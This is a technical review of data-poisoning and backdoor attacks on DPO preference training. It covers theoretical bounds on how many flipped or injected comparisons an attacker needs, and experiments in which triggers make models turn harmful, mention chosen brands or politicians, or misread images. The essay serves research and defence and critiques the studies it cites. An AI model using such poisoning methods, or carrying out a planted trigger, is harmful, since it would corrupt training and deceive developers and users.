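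A model with two parameters shows why poisoning prompts that contain a trigger can leave the rest of its behaviour intact. Let the margin in favour of the safe response be a on ordinary prompts and a + b on prompts with the trigger. Honest pairs affect only a. Suppose enough of them disagree that a settles near 2.2. The poisoned pairs push both a and b down. No honest pair contains the trigger, so nothing pushes b back up and it keeps falling. Once a + b is far below zero, the model ranks the poisoned pairs as labelled, their weight drops towards 0, and they stop pulling on a. The model then prefers the safe response on ordinary prompts and the harmful one on triggered prompts.

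Pairs count as one kind when the model can't tell them apart. If it couldn't detect the trigger, the 212 pairs would be the same kind as the other 42,325 and have almost no effect. If it can recognise every pair individually, each pair is its own kind, and its local share is either 0 or 100%.

### What β changes

The local share formula doesn't contain β because β multiplies the gradient from every pair, honest or false, and so doesn't change the margin at which they balance. But β does affect how far the model must move from the reference policy to reach that margin. For a margin of m, the log-odds between the two responses must change by m / β. With one label in ten flipped, the best-fitting margin is 2.2, so the log-odds change by 4.4 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, and by 22 at β = 0.1, their usual setting.

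The same multiplication applies when most labels favor the false response. Suppose an attacker controls 52% of the labels on one kind of pair, which gives a margin of only −0.08. At β = 0.1, the odds of the honest response against the false one fall to 45% of what they were under the reference policy. At β = 0.01, they fall to about one three-thousandth. Chowdhury and colleagues note that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and that as β grows without limit, the policy stays identical to the reference. With a very low β, an attacker who controls a slight majority of the labels can therefore shift the model heavily toward the false response.

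A smaller β weakens a flip only a little relative to the honest pairs that oppose it, because their contributions to the gradient shrink by the same factor. A passage in the attack paper by Yang and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. They note that a flip shifts the gradient by βv, so a smaller β makes each flip weaker, and an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given target gradient. That is correct if the target gradient is fixed, but honest pairs make up most of that gradient, so it shrinks as well.

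The effect of β also depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, a low β makes each step smaller, so in a short run the policy might move less than it would with a higher β. Rafailov et al. and Pathmanathan et al. both used RMSprop, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels most of this reduction. Using RMSprop, Pathmanathan et al. found that lower values of β made poisoning more effective, as the log-odds calculation suggests.

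When the local share is 100%, no value of β gives a finite stopping point, because all the labels on triggered prompts agree and the loss always falls a little further as the margin grows. A higher β makes the policy move less for any given margin, but DPO's loss has no separate term that penalizes distance from the reference policy.

### Repeated passes over the data

At the start of training every margin is 0, so true and false labels have the same gradient weight of 0.5. As the model learns the general pattern from the correctly labeled majority, the weight of those pairs falls and that of flipped pairs rises. Labels that contradict the pattern therefore have relatively more influence in a second or third pass over the data.

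The model learns different things from these later pushes depending on what the flipped pairs have in common. Randomly flipped pairs share little, so a large model can reduce their loss mainly by memorising individual pairs, which may not change its answers to other prompts much. Triggered pairs all contain the trigger, so the model can reduce the loss on all of them at once by learning to respond to it.

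Each visit to a pair changes the model less as the model fits the labels better. In an idealised case where the first visit raises the pair's margin by 0.5, and each later visit raises it in proportion to the remaining weight, the margin reaches about 2.2 after ten visits and 4.6 after a hundred. Visits to all triggered pairs count towards this total, so extra passes can partly make up for a small number of poisoned pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning grew stronger with more passes.

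Conservative DPO is a variant of DPO that treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this subtracts ε from the weight of every pair. The weight becomes σ(−m) − ε, where m is the margin, and it reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε) / ε). With ε = 0.1, training stops raising the margin at 2.2, even if every label agrees. This limits how strongly the model learns a backdoor, but on triggered pairs the model still settles at a margin of 2.2 in favour of the wrong response.

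### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of a pair's two responses have changed relative to each other, so the loss can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one with 0.01 (whole responses normally have far smaller probabilities). If training lowers them to 0.01 and 0.001, the loss falls because the preferred response's probability has halved while the rejected one's has fallen tenfold. The 0.019 of probability they lost has gone to responses that no annotator compared. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which losses of this type drive both probabilities to zero.

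An attacker who flips the kettle label teaches the model to favour the knife over citric acid, but can't ensure that the model will recommend the knife. It might recommend something that appears in neither response, and the fixed dataset has no comparison that would correct or reinforce that recommendation.

Which other responses benefit depends on how the model generalises. For log-linear policies, the effect of one gradient descent step can be calculated exactly. Let v be the feature difference between the better and worse responses in the flipped pair, and u the same difference in another pair. With learning rate η, the flip changes the margin on the other pair by −ηβ² v · u. This lowers the margin if u and v point in similar directions, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and has no immediate effect if they are at right angles. A flip on the kettle pair could therefore weaken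 the model's preference for gentle methods over scraping in questions about ovens or windows, if the features represent those choices in a similar way.

Honest pairs spread their influence by the same rule, and they can cancel a flip only in directions where their own features differ. Chowdhury and colleagues prove guarantees for log-linear policies, but these require the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. A trigger that never occurs in honest data creates a direction in which only the attacker's pairs vary, so the poisoned labels alone determine what the model learns in that direction.

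## How many false comparisons does an attacker need in theory?

Theorists have analysed two versions of this question. Nika and colleagues study injected comparisons, while Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues study flipped labels. In both versions, the attacker picks a complete target policy and wants training to produce it.

For DPO, the first two groups assume log-linear policies, so each policy is a list of parameters θ. The reference policy has parameters θ_ref, and the target policy has parameters θ†. Both groups also add a penalty to the standard DPO loss, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖², which grows with the distance from the reference policy. With this penalty, every dataset has exactly one best θ, so an attacker who knows the dataset can calculate where training will end.

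### Injection with no honest data

The simplest case is an attacker who writes the whole dataset. The penalty pulls the parameters back towards θ_ref, and the attacker's pairs have to hold them at θ†. Training stops where the two pulls cancel. Write v for a pair's feature difference and m for its margin at the target, as before:

Σ β · σ(−m) · v = λ(θ† − θ_ref)

Now take the inner product of both sides with θ† − θ_ref. A pair's margin is βv · (θ† − θ_ref), so the equation becomes

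Σ m · σ(−m) = λD²

where D is the distance between θ† and θ_ref. Each pair contributes m · σ(−m) to the left-hand side. This is small when m is near zero, because the pair has little to do with the target, and small again when m is large, because the model already agrees with the label and gives the pair little weight. The most that any pair can contribute is about 0.278, at a margin of 1.28. The attacker therefore needs at least λD² / 0.278 pairs.

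With λ = 1 and D = 10, that is 359.1. Nika and colleagues build the poisoned dataset in two equal halves, so they round up to an even number and get 360. Their bound also lets the attacker miss the target slightly. If a squared distance of ε′ from θ† still counts as success, the number is

2 · ⌈ λ(D − √ε′)² / (2 × 0.278) ⌉

They prove that an attacker who can write suitable pairs needs no more than this, so the theory almost completely answers the question when there is no honest data. The upper and lower bounds use different values of ε′ because a given distance between parameters doesn't correspond to one fixed distance between policies, but this difference disappears when the tolerance is negligible.

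The bound of 360 pairs mostly reflects λ, the strength of the added penalty. At λ = 0.01 the same calculation gives 4 pairs, and at λ = 0, as in standard DPO, it gives zero because no penalty counteracts the attacker's pairs.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can write two responses with any feature difference, and so can always reach the ideal margin of 1.28. That is why it doesn't contain β. But the same theory limits each response's features to a length of 1, so two responses can differ by at most 2. At β = 0.1 and D = 10, the largest possible margin is 2, which is enough. At β = 0.01 it is 0.2, so a pair can contribute only 0.09 and the attacker needs more than 1,100 pairs.

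### Injection into an honest dataset

Suppose the dataset already contains n honest comparisons, and that training on them alone would give parameters θ_clean. With negligible tolerance, the upper bound is, apart from rounding,

(nβ + λ) · ‖θ† − θ_clean‖ · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_ref‖) / 0.278

The first factor bounds how quickly the pull of the honest data and the penalty can grow with distance. The second is the distance from the honest result to the target, so the product of the two bounds how strong that pull can be when the model is at the target. The third factor is a loose bound on how far the poisoned model is from the reference policy. The division by 0.278 arises for the same reason as before.

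The lower bound is the number of false comparisons needed with an empty dataset minus n, the number of honest comparisons. Nika and colleagues subtract n because, in the attacker's best case, the honest comparisons are ones the attacker would have written anyway. The bound therefore sets a minimum on the total number of pairs in the file, honest and false combined. Once n exceeds that minimum, the lower bound is negative and uninformative.

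The table applies both bounds to a target at distance 10 from the reference policy and from the honestly trained policy, with λ = 1, β = 0.1 and the reference policy's parameters all zero.

| Honest comparisons | Attacker needs at least | Attacker never needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 100 | 260 | about 12,000 |
| 1,000 | no information | about 109,000 |
| 100,000 | no information | about 10.8 million |

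For a dataset of realistic size, the answer is therefore between zero and a hundred times the honest data. With 100,000 comparisons, the lower bound is positive only if the target is more than 167 away from the reference policy. Nika and colleagues argue that this requirement isn't restrictive, since attackers usually want something very different from the reference policy. That may be true of some attacks, but a distance of 167 allows the log-odds between two responses to change by up to 334, which is a lot to assume. Their theorem comparing DPO with reward-model pipelines has the same weakness, because it relies on this lower bound.

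In the introduction to a later paper, Yang and colleagues overstate this result by writing that the number of pairs an attacker needs to add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. The linear growth appears only in the upper bound, which gives a number that is always enough. In their appendix, they say only that a large set "may be needed".

For many targets, the number of false comparisons needed could still plausibly grow linearly with the number of honest ones. If honest comparisons contradict the target, then twice as many of the same kinds pull the model away from it twice as strongly. But an attacker can choose a target that differs from honest behaviour only where the honest data has little influence, such as on prompts with a trigger. Adding more ordinary comparisons needn't increase the number of false ones required for that attack.

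### Flips as a subset problem

An attacker who can only flip labels can use only the pairs already in the file. The previous section showed that, for a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters are. Yang and colleagues use this to turn the attack into a vector-addition problem.

Let g† be the gradient of the honest loss, penalty included, at the target parameters. If g† were zero, training on honest data would already end at the target. Otherwise the attacker must cancel it with a set of pairs whose shifts add up to −g†, and the smallest such set gives the attack with the fewest flips. Finding that set is a sparse approximation problem, which means building a given vector from as few items on a fixed list as possible. Unusually for such a problem, the attacker must use each item exactly once or not at all, since nobody can flip a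 label by half or three times.

The shifts don't have to cancel g† exactly. If they leave a remainder of length ε, the trained parameters end up within ε/λ of the target. The penalty makes this guarantee possible by preventing the loss from being nearly flat around its lowest point.

Finding the smallest set, or even deciding whether any set works, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. For example, if the policy has a single feature, each shift is a number, and the attacker has to decide whether some of the numbers add up exactly to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and with 50 pairs there are already about 10¹⁵ subsets. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a developer can't count on it for protection. An attacker may accept an approximate answer or face an easy instance.

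A simple lower bound avoids the search altogether. Features have length at most 1, so no shift is longer than 2β, and K flips together can't move the gradient by more than 2βK. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, or (‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β) with a tolerance of ε. Reaching this number requires every flip to have the maximum length and point in exactly the right direction.

### Does a low β make flips more expensive?

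The bound has β in the denominator, but g† shrinks as β falls (see the previous section), so a lower β doesn't necessarily mean more flips. The net effect depends on the penalty.

Written out and divided by β, g† is

g†/β = −Σ σ(−m) · v + (λ/β)(θ† − θ_ref)

where the sum runs over the honest pairs and m is again a pair's margin at the target. In the first term, β has cancelled except inside the margins. In the second, it hasn't.

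For example, an attacker might face 1,000 honest pairs that the model can't tell apart, all with the maximum feature difference of 2, and want to lower the log-odds of the honest response by 10 relative to the reference policy. The bound is exact in this case, apart from rounding up.

| β | Flips needed without the penalty (λ = 0) | Flips needed with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 994 | 999 |
| 0.1 | 732 | 757 |
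| 0.01 | 525 | 775 |
| 0.001 | 503 | impossible |

Without the penalty, a lower β helps the attacker, because a smaller majority of false labels produces the same change in log-odds. With the penalty, a very low β protects the model, because it weakens every comparison without weakening the penalty. Standard DPO corresponds to the column without the penalty, so the theory agrees with the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which a low β made poisoning easier.

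### Ruling out an attack with K flips

The simple bound assumes that all the shifts could point the same way. Yang and colleagues prove two conditions that take their actual directions into account. If either one holds, no choice of K flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero:

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

V is the matrix whose columns are the shifts, and ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The first condition follows because a choice of K flips corresponds to a vector with K ones and zeros elsewhere, which has length √K. In the second condition, B is the length of the longest shift and μ is the coherence of the dataset, the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. If all the shifts are at right angles, μ is 0 and K of them add up to a length of at most B√K. If two are parallel, μ is 1 and the condition guarantees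 only a limit of BK, the same as adding the lengths.

For 100 flips of length 1, adding the lengths gives a limit of 100. A coherence μ of 0.263 lowers the limit to 52, and a coherence of 0.807 lowers it only to 90. Yang and colleagues measured these two coherences in subsets of SHP, the first chosen for low coherence and the second at random. Because μ is a maximum over all pairs of comparisons, two near-duplicates in a large file are enough to push it close to 1. The second condition is therefore unlikely to help with a full preference dataset unless someone removes such duplicates first.

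To use either condition, a developer would also need to know the target policy, because g† depends on it. The developer could then show that 100 flips won't produce that particular policy, but couldn't certify the dataset against every policy they would dislike. When neither condition holds, an attack may or may not exist.

### Two ways to search for the flips

Yang and colleagues offer two solvers, which suit different sizes of problem. The first allows any whole number of copies of each shift, although a real attacker can use each shift only once. The possible sums then form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and established algorithms can look for a grid point close to −g†. A penalty on the number of copies favours solutions that correspond to real flips.

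Its two guarantees require different penalties. A strong enough penalty ensures that the best solution never uses more than one copy of a shift, while a weak enough penalty ensures that the best solution is the smallest successful set of flips. On the SHP data, the first guarantee needed a penalty above 6.7 and the second needed one below about 1.3. The solver worked well at the weak settings and failed at the strong ones. The paper proves that no single setting works for every dataset and target. Both guarantees apply to the exact best solution, but the algorithm finds an approximate one whose worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

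The second solver is greedy. It picks the pair whose shift is most nearly parallel to what remains of the target, subtracts that shift, and repeats until it runs out of budget or little of the target remains. It provably finds the right K flips if the coherence is below b / ((2K − 1)B), where b is the length of the shortest shift. Even when all the shifts have equal length, the guarantee for ten flips requires a coherence below 0.053. The solver often does better than the guarantee. On artificial data with a coherence of 0.197, the guarantee covered only three flips, and accuracy declined gradually beyond that.

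### Tests on Reddit comparisons

To test the solvers on real data, Yang and colleagues used a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model, to convert each SHP response into 768 features, and trained a log-linear policy on these features with β = 1. They then took 50 comparisons, flipped the labels of 7 at random, and defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. The solvers had to identify the 7 flipped labels.

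In the run that directly compared the lattice solver with the greedy one, both found all 7. The lattice solver took 0.69 seconds and the greedy solver took about 1/7,000 of a second. After retraining, the poisoned policy was 0.224 away from the policy trained on honest labels, compared with roughly 0.012 from the target in the SHP runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the flips moved the model to the target and away from honest training.

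The second distance is weaker evidence than the recovery of all 7 flips. When a strong penalty made the lattice solver miss most of the true flips, the distance to the target changed only mildly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, on which different sets of flips can lead to similar policies. But their analysis predicts that a strong penalty makes the solver select too few flips. If it selects almost none, the data stays almost uncorrupted, and the resulting policy should be about 0.224 from the target. I can't reconcile these results unless the two distances come from different training conditions, so the ratio of 19 between them may not be meaningful.

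The larger test ran 200 trials with 401 comparisons, 10 true flips and a budget of 15. On the low-coherence subset, the greedy solver often cancelled nearly all of the target gradient after about ten choices. On the random subset, it made more wrong choices, and later choices sometimes increased the remaining gradient. The guarantee covered two flips in the low-coherence subset and one in the random subset, so the solver again worked beyond the guaranteed range. As in the smaller test, the policy distance barely depended on how many true flips the solver found.

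All these targets came from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. That is reasonable for checking whether a solver works, but it doesn't show how often an attacker's own target is reachable. Flipping labels in 50 comparisons can produce only finitely many policies. A policy that an attacker chooses independently will almost never match one of them exactly, and nobody measured how close the nearest one would typically be.

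The tests also did not cover the hard version of the problem, which arises when pairs greatly outnumber features, as they do in most preference datasets. Fifty shifts with 768 entries each will normally be linearly independent, leaving aside any pair whose flip has no effect, and so will 401. The equation then has only one solution even if fractional flips are allowed, and ordinary least squares would find it. In addition, some shifts had a length of 3.47, while the lower bound assumes a maximum of 2β, which is 2 here. For this data the bound would have to be ‖g†‖ / 3.47.

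### More pairs than features

Kusaka and colleagues published an analysis of this situation in November 2025, some months before Yang and colleagues presented theirs as the first theory of label flips on offline RLHF. Kusaka and colleagues avoid the subset problem by allowing labels to change by fractions. If many annotators judge each pair, for example, an attacker might change the share who prefer the first response from 100% to 70%. Finding the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goal is then a convex problem. When size is measured by the total amount of change, it is a linear program that standard software can solve.

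One approach is to start with an attack that already works and look for a smaller set of label changes with the same effect. Two sets of label changes train the same linear reward model if their weighted feature differences add up to the same vector. Matching that vector takes one equation per feature. When the dataset has far more pairs than features, many sets of changes satisfy the equations, and some are smaller than the original. With at least as many features as pairs, usually only the original set does, so the attack can't be made smaller. In tests on artificial data, this method found attacks with fewer changes once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

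Real labels are usually all or nothing, so the last step is to round the fractional labels. This kind of linear program has an optimal solution with no more fractional labels than features, so rounding matters less as the dataset grows. On the artificial data, with one annotator per pair and a large enough dataset, the rounding error was about a tenth of the attack's total effect.

The method also reduced the number of flips when DPO trained every layer of the language models, although its theory assumes fixed features. Kusaka and colleagues began with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make responses longer. On the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, their method removed between 20% and 30% of the flips, depending on the model. On a safety dataset of 73,907 pairs, it removed 8% to 13%. It removed no flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where holding out a fifth for testing left fewer pairs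 than features.

On HH-RLHF, the attacks that used fewer flips still worked, but part of the reduction came from accepting a weaker effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, the original attack lengthened responses by 55% and the one with fewer flips by 27%. The two Llama 2 models kept about four-fifths of the effect.

Kusaka and colleagues' theory also suggests that a model with richer features is harder to attack, because each added feature is another equation that the attacker's changes have to satisfy. This holds only if the features stay fixed and the richer set includes the poorer one. If the model can learn new features during training, then in the worst case for the developer the attacker has to satisfy only one equation, and the minimum number of false comparisons could be far lower. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic, because the model would have to learn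 features that happen to suit the attacker.

### What these counts leave out

An attacker has to know the honest dataset, the features and how the developer will train to calculate g†. An annotator who sees only their own assignments would have to flip more labels or guess which ones matter. The solvers' success with complete information is weak evidence of how they would perform without it.

The log-linear assumption could make the theory overestimate or underestimate how many flips an attacker needs. It keeps the features fixed, so the model can't learn to recognise a trigger that its features don't already represent, while a full language model might learn to do so from a few hundred examples. But it also lets the attacker calculate every flip's effect in advance, and in a full network those effects change during training. The theory also assumes that the developer trains on every pair,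 including suspicious ones, and continues until the loss reaches its minimum, whereas real runs often stop after one to three passes over the data.

Perhaps the largest omission is that none of the bounds covers an attacker who is free to choose among target policies. Someone who wants a model to recommend a certain product, or to write insecure code when given a trigger, doesn't care what the model does the rest of the time. A huge number of policies would meet that goal, and the one that needs the fewest false comparisons may need far fewer than a policy fixed in advance.

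## What happened when language models were trained on poisoned comparisons?

Researchers have also tested attacks on real language models, with looser goals than producing an exact target policy. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Pathmanathan and colleagues published what they believe was the first systematic study of poisoning under DPO. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three now-old models with seven billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

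They used the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested both a backdoor, with the trigger at the end of each poisoned prompt, and plain label flips. To measure harm, they had GPT-4 rate responses to 200 test prompts from 1 (the model declined a harmful request) to 5 (the model followed it exactly). They also scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data, and measured the backdoor's effect as the gap between the scores with and without the trigger.

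These are the results for Llama 2 after five epochs, or passes over the data:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs (about) | Harm rating, random pairs | Harm rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
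| 5% | 2,126 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

With random pairs, poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% did not visibly change the harm ratings from those of the model with only 42 poisoned pairs. A local share of 100% does not limit how far the model can eventually move, but training on 212 random pairs five times each did not move it far.

Reversing the selected pairs, which had the largest margins under a cleanly trained model, probably worked better because such pairs are more likely to contrast a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer. Many harmlessness comparisons involve two responses that are about equally safe, and reversing those teaches a model little about harm.

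Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data is as effective as poisoning a random 4–5%. Llama 2's harm ratings support this, at 3.42 for 0.5% selected and 3.43 for 4% random. The reward gaps, which the preprint gives for all three models, support it less well. On Gemma, the gap was 2.49 for 0.5% selected and 5.25 for 4% random. Poisoning a selected 1% produced a gap close to that of a random 4% on Llama 2 and Gemma, and a larger one on Mistral, so a fairer summary is that one selected pair had about the same effect as four random ones. The measurements are also noisy. GPT-4 rated Llama 2 as less harmful at 5% random poisoning than at 4%, even though the reward gap increased.

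Extra training epochs strengthened the attack most when few pairs were poisoned. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned, the harm rating rose from 2.09 after two epochs to 3.42 after five. With 4% poisoned, it had already reached 4.18 after two epochs. A lower β also strengthened the attack. Choosing pairs by gradient direction, or spreading them across topics, worked no better than ranking them by margin.

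The lists of top-ranked pairs overlapped little between models, so pairs selected with one model would probably work poorly against another. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test this, and a pair outside the target model's top 0.5% might still have a large margin.

Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels, more than 10,000 pairs, had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Random flips at 50% leave the labels uninformative, so the 25% attack seems to have cancelled what the model would have learned about safety from the comparisons, but done little more. Pathmanathan and colleagues call a rate of 25% impractical in the real world. Defence studies often use plain flips at similar rates. For example, *TPO*, a 2026 paper on robust DPO, flips 10–40% of pairs in a small benchmark about emotions.

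### Twenty-two models

One dataset and three similar models are a narrow basis for general claims. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024; final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The main experiments used DPO with LoRA for one epoch and covered two types of attack with four targets each, for eight scenarios in total.

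The first type, content injection, is meant to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt contains a trigger. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, about 4,800 pairs, by adding the trigger to each prompt and having GPT-4o-mini work the target into the preferred response with as few changes as possible. The label in such a pair can still be correct, so an auditor who checked only whether the better response was labeled as preferred would usually find nothing wrong. A reward model gave the edited Tesla responses an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected responses.

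The other type of attack, which Fu and colleagues call alignment deterioration, lowers a model's helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following when the trigger is present. They added the trigger to 3,098 pairs, 5% of UltraFeedback, and reversed the labels. To make the flips hard to notice, they chose pairs whose responses were close in overall quality but far apart in the targeted quality. In the helpfulness attack, the two responses scored an average of 14.35 and 14.15 overall, but 4.34 and 2.43 for helpfulness.

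The success of content injection varied widely between models. Compared with training on clean data, poisoning increased the share of responses mentioning the target by an average, over the four targets, that ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied by target within a single model. With the same trigger and poisoning rate, Llama-3-8B's mentions of Trump rose by 86 percentage points, while its mentions of Tesla rose by only 6. Training Yi-1.5-9B for up to five epochs did not raise its mentions of Tesla or Trump by as much as ten points.

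The alignment deterioration attack gave more uniform results. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points from the clean models' scores of 41 to 65. Honesty never fell by more than 12 points. The poisoned honesty pairs had about the same gap in ratings as the helpfulness pairs, so weaker poisoning doesn't explain the difference. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models scored within two points of the clean ones in both types of attack.

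Larger models were not reliably safer. The table shows rounded average results for the six model families that Fu and colleagues tested at more than one size.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions of the target | Fall in the targeted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
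| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Content injection shows no consistent pattern. In the last column, the larger model always lost more, but larger models also start with higher scores, so they can lose more points. From the 0.5-billion to the 14-billion Qwen 2.5 model, the helpfulness attack removed between 75% and 82% of the clean model's score, with no clear trend. On this evidence, size neither protects a model nor makes it much more vulnerable.

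### Poisoning rate and effect

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% on three models, and found a log-linear relation between the rate and how often a model mentioned the target. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, their fitted line is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of responses that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate, both written as fractions. With no poisoning, the formula gives 0.06%, which matches the clean model's 5 mentions in 8,552 responses. Each further percentage point of poisoning multiplies the frequency by e^1.4337, or about 4.2. The predicted frequency is therefore 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 1.1% at 2%, 4.5% at 3%, 19% at 4% and 79% at 5%. The measured frequency at 3% was 5.7%, reasonably close to the prediction.

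The formula from Fu and colleagues suggests that a minimal amount of poisoned data would change the model little in this attack, although they take it to mean that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 1,600 pairs, Llama-3-8B would mention Tesla about 22 times in 8,552 responses. Most of the effect comes from the last percentage point or two of poisoned data, so an attacker with half the necessary pairs would achieve far less than half the result.

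The DPO gradient offers a possible explanation. Early in training, every pair has a weight close to 0.5, so each poisoned pair might raise the log-odds of mentioning the target by a similar amount. While mentions are rare, adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies their frequency by a constant. The frequency can't keep multiplying this way once mentions are common. The formula for Llama-3-8B would pass a predicted frequency of 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5.2%.

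The relation also fits some cases badly. At 3% poisoning, the line for Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B predicts a frequency of 6.5%, but the model mentioned Tesla in 65% of its responses. The line for Trump on Llama-3-8B predicts 189%, which is impossible. The log-linear form may be useful for describing weak attacks, but a developer can't use it to find a safe poisoning rate for a new model.

The choice of trigger could matter as much as the poisoning rate. Fu and colleagues used a common short question in their main experiments, then repeated the Tesla attack with seven other triggers. On Llama-3-8B, the increase in mentions ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points, and phrases that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best. Such phrases are less likely to appear in the honest data, and the model can probably distinguish them more easily from ordinary text. The main results may therefore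 understate the effect that the same number of poisoned pairs could have with a different trigger.

### Triggers that were not in the data

A backdoor can also respond to signals that the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues added a statement of the current year to every prompt in a dataset. The honest pairs gave the year as 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% gave it as 2024 or 2025. After training, Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave the year as 2020 or 2021, and 27 for the two poisoned years. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. Qwen-1.5-14B behaved similarly. Using version numbers instead of years produced the same pattern, though it was weaker on Llama-3-8B.

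The models learned to treat later years differently from earlier ones because the data was constructed to teach them that distinction. Nothing in the experiment indicates that they worked out whether they were in training, so Fu and colleagues go too far in calling the result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once people are using it. The result still matters in practice, because a developer who found the two poisoned years and tested the model only on those would miss other years that also activate the backdoor.

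Rewording a trigger weakened its effect. Six paraphrases of the standard trigger question reduced Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 points for the original wording.

### Other offline losses

Several losses compete with DPO for training on fixed comparisons. Fu and colleagues tried four of them with Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, using the deterioration attack:

- IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. It pulls the difference in log-probability ratios towards a fixed target, and penalizes overshooting the target as well as falling short.
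- rDPO is the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random flips.
- SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length.
- SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing two responses apart once the gap is large enough, and adds a term that imitates the preferred response.

| Loss | Fall in helpfulness with the trigger | Fall in harmlessness with the trigger | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
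|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |

IPO was the most resistant to poisoning, and its loss gives some theoretical reason to expect this. Unlike DPO's loss, it starts to rise once the margin passes its target, even when all the labels on triggered prompts agree. But poisoning also changed the IPO model's helpfulness by 21 points on prompts without the trigger, the largest such change in the table. A developer might notice this damage more easily. rDPO gave little protection, perhaps because it assumes that labels are flipped at random, and here all the flips were on triggered prompts. All these results come from a single model, so the small differences between the other losses may not be meaningful.

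KTO was not in this comparison, but it proved more vulnerable than DPO in the user-rating attack of Hillel and colleagues.

### Newer models and images

Experiments on text still often use models from 2024 or earlier. The most recent models in this literature also handle images. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacked four of them (two versions each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5) by training them with DPO on comparisons whose labels were all correct.

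In one test, the attacker wants the model to call red traffic lights green. The attacker contributes photographs of green lights, each with the response "green" correctly preferred to "red", but first changes each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An algorithm uses the model's public starting weights to choose these changes, so that training on the pair moves the parameters in the direction that would make the model prefer "green" for photographs of red lights. The attacker doesn't need to alter the photographs that the model sees after training.

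Jian and Yang used the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to compare this with flipped labels on unaltered photographs. Each figure is the share of new photographs for which the model gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three runs.

| Attacker's goal | Poisoning rate | Altered images, correct labels | Unaltered images, flipped labels | Random changes to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Trump Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 2.5% |
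| Call red cars blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| Call red lights green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 1.0% |

The altered images worked about as well as false labels, so an attacker who can adjust the images doesn't need false labels. This also makes one assumption from the theory more plausible. Nika and colleagues assume that an attacker can give a pair almost any numerical features, which is difficult with ordinary sentences but easier with images, because pixels can be changed in tiny steps.

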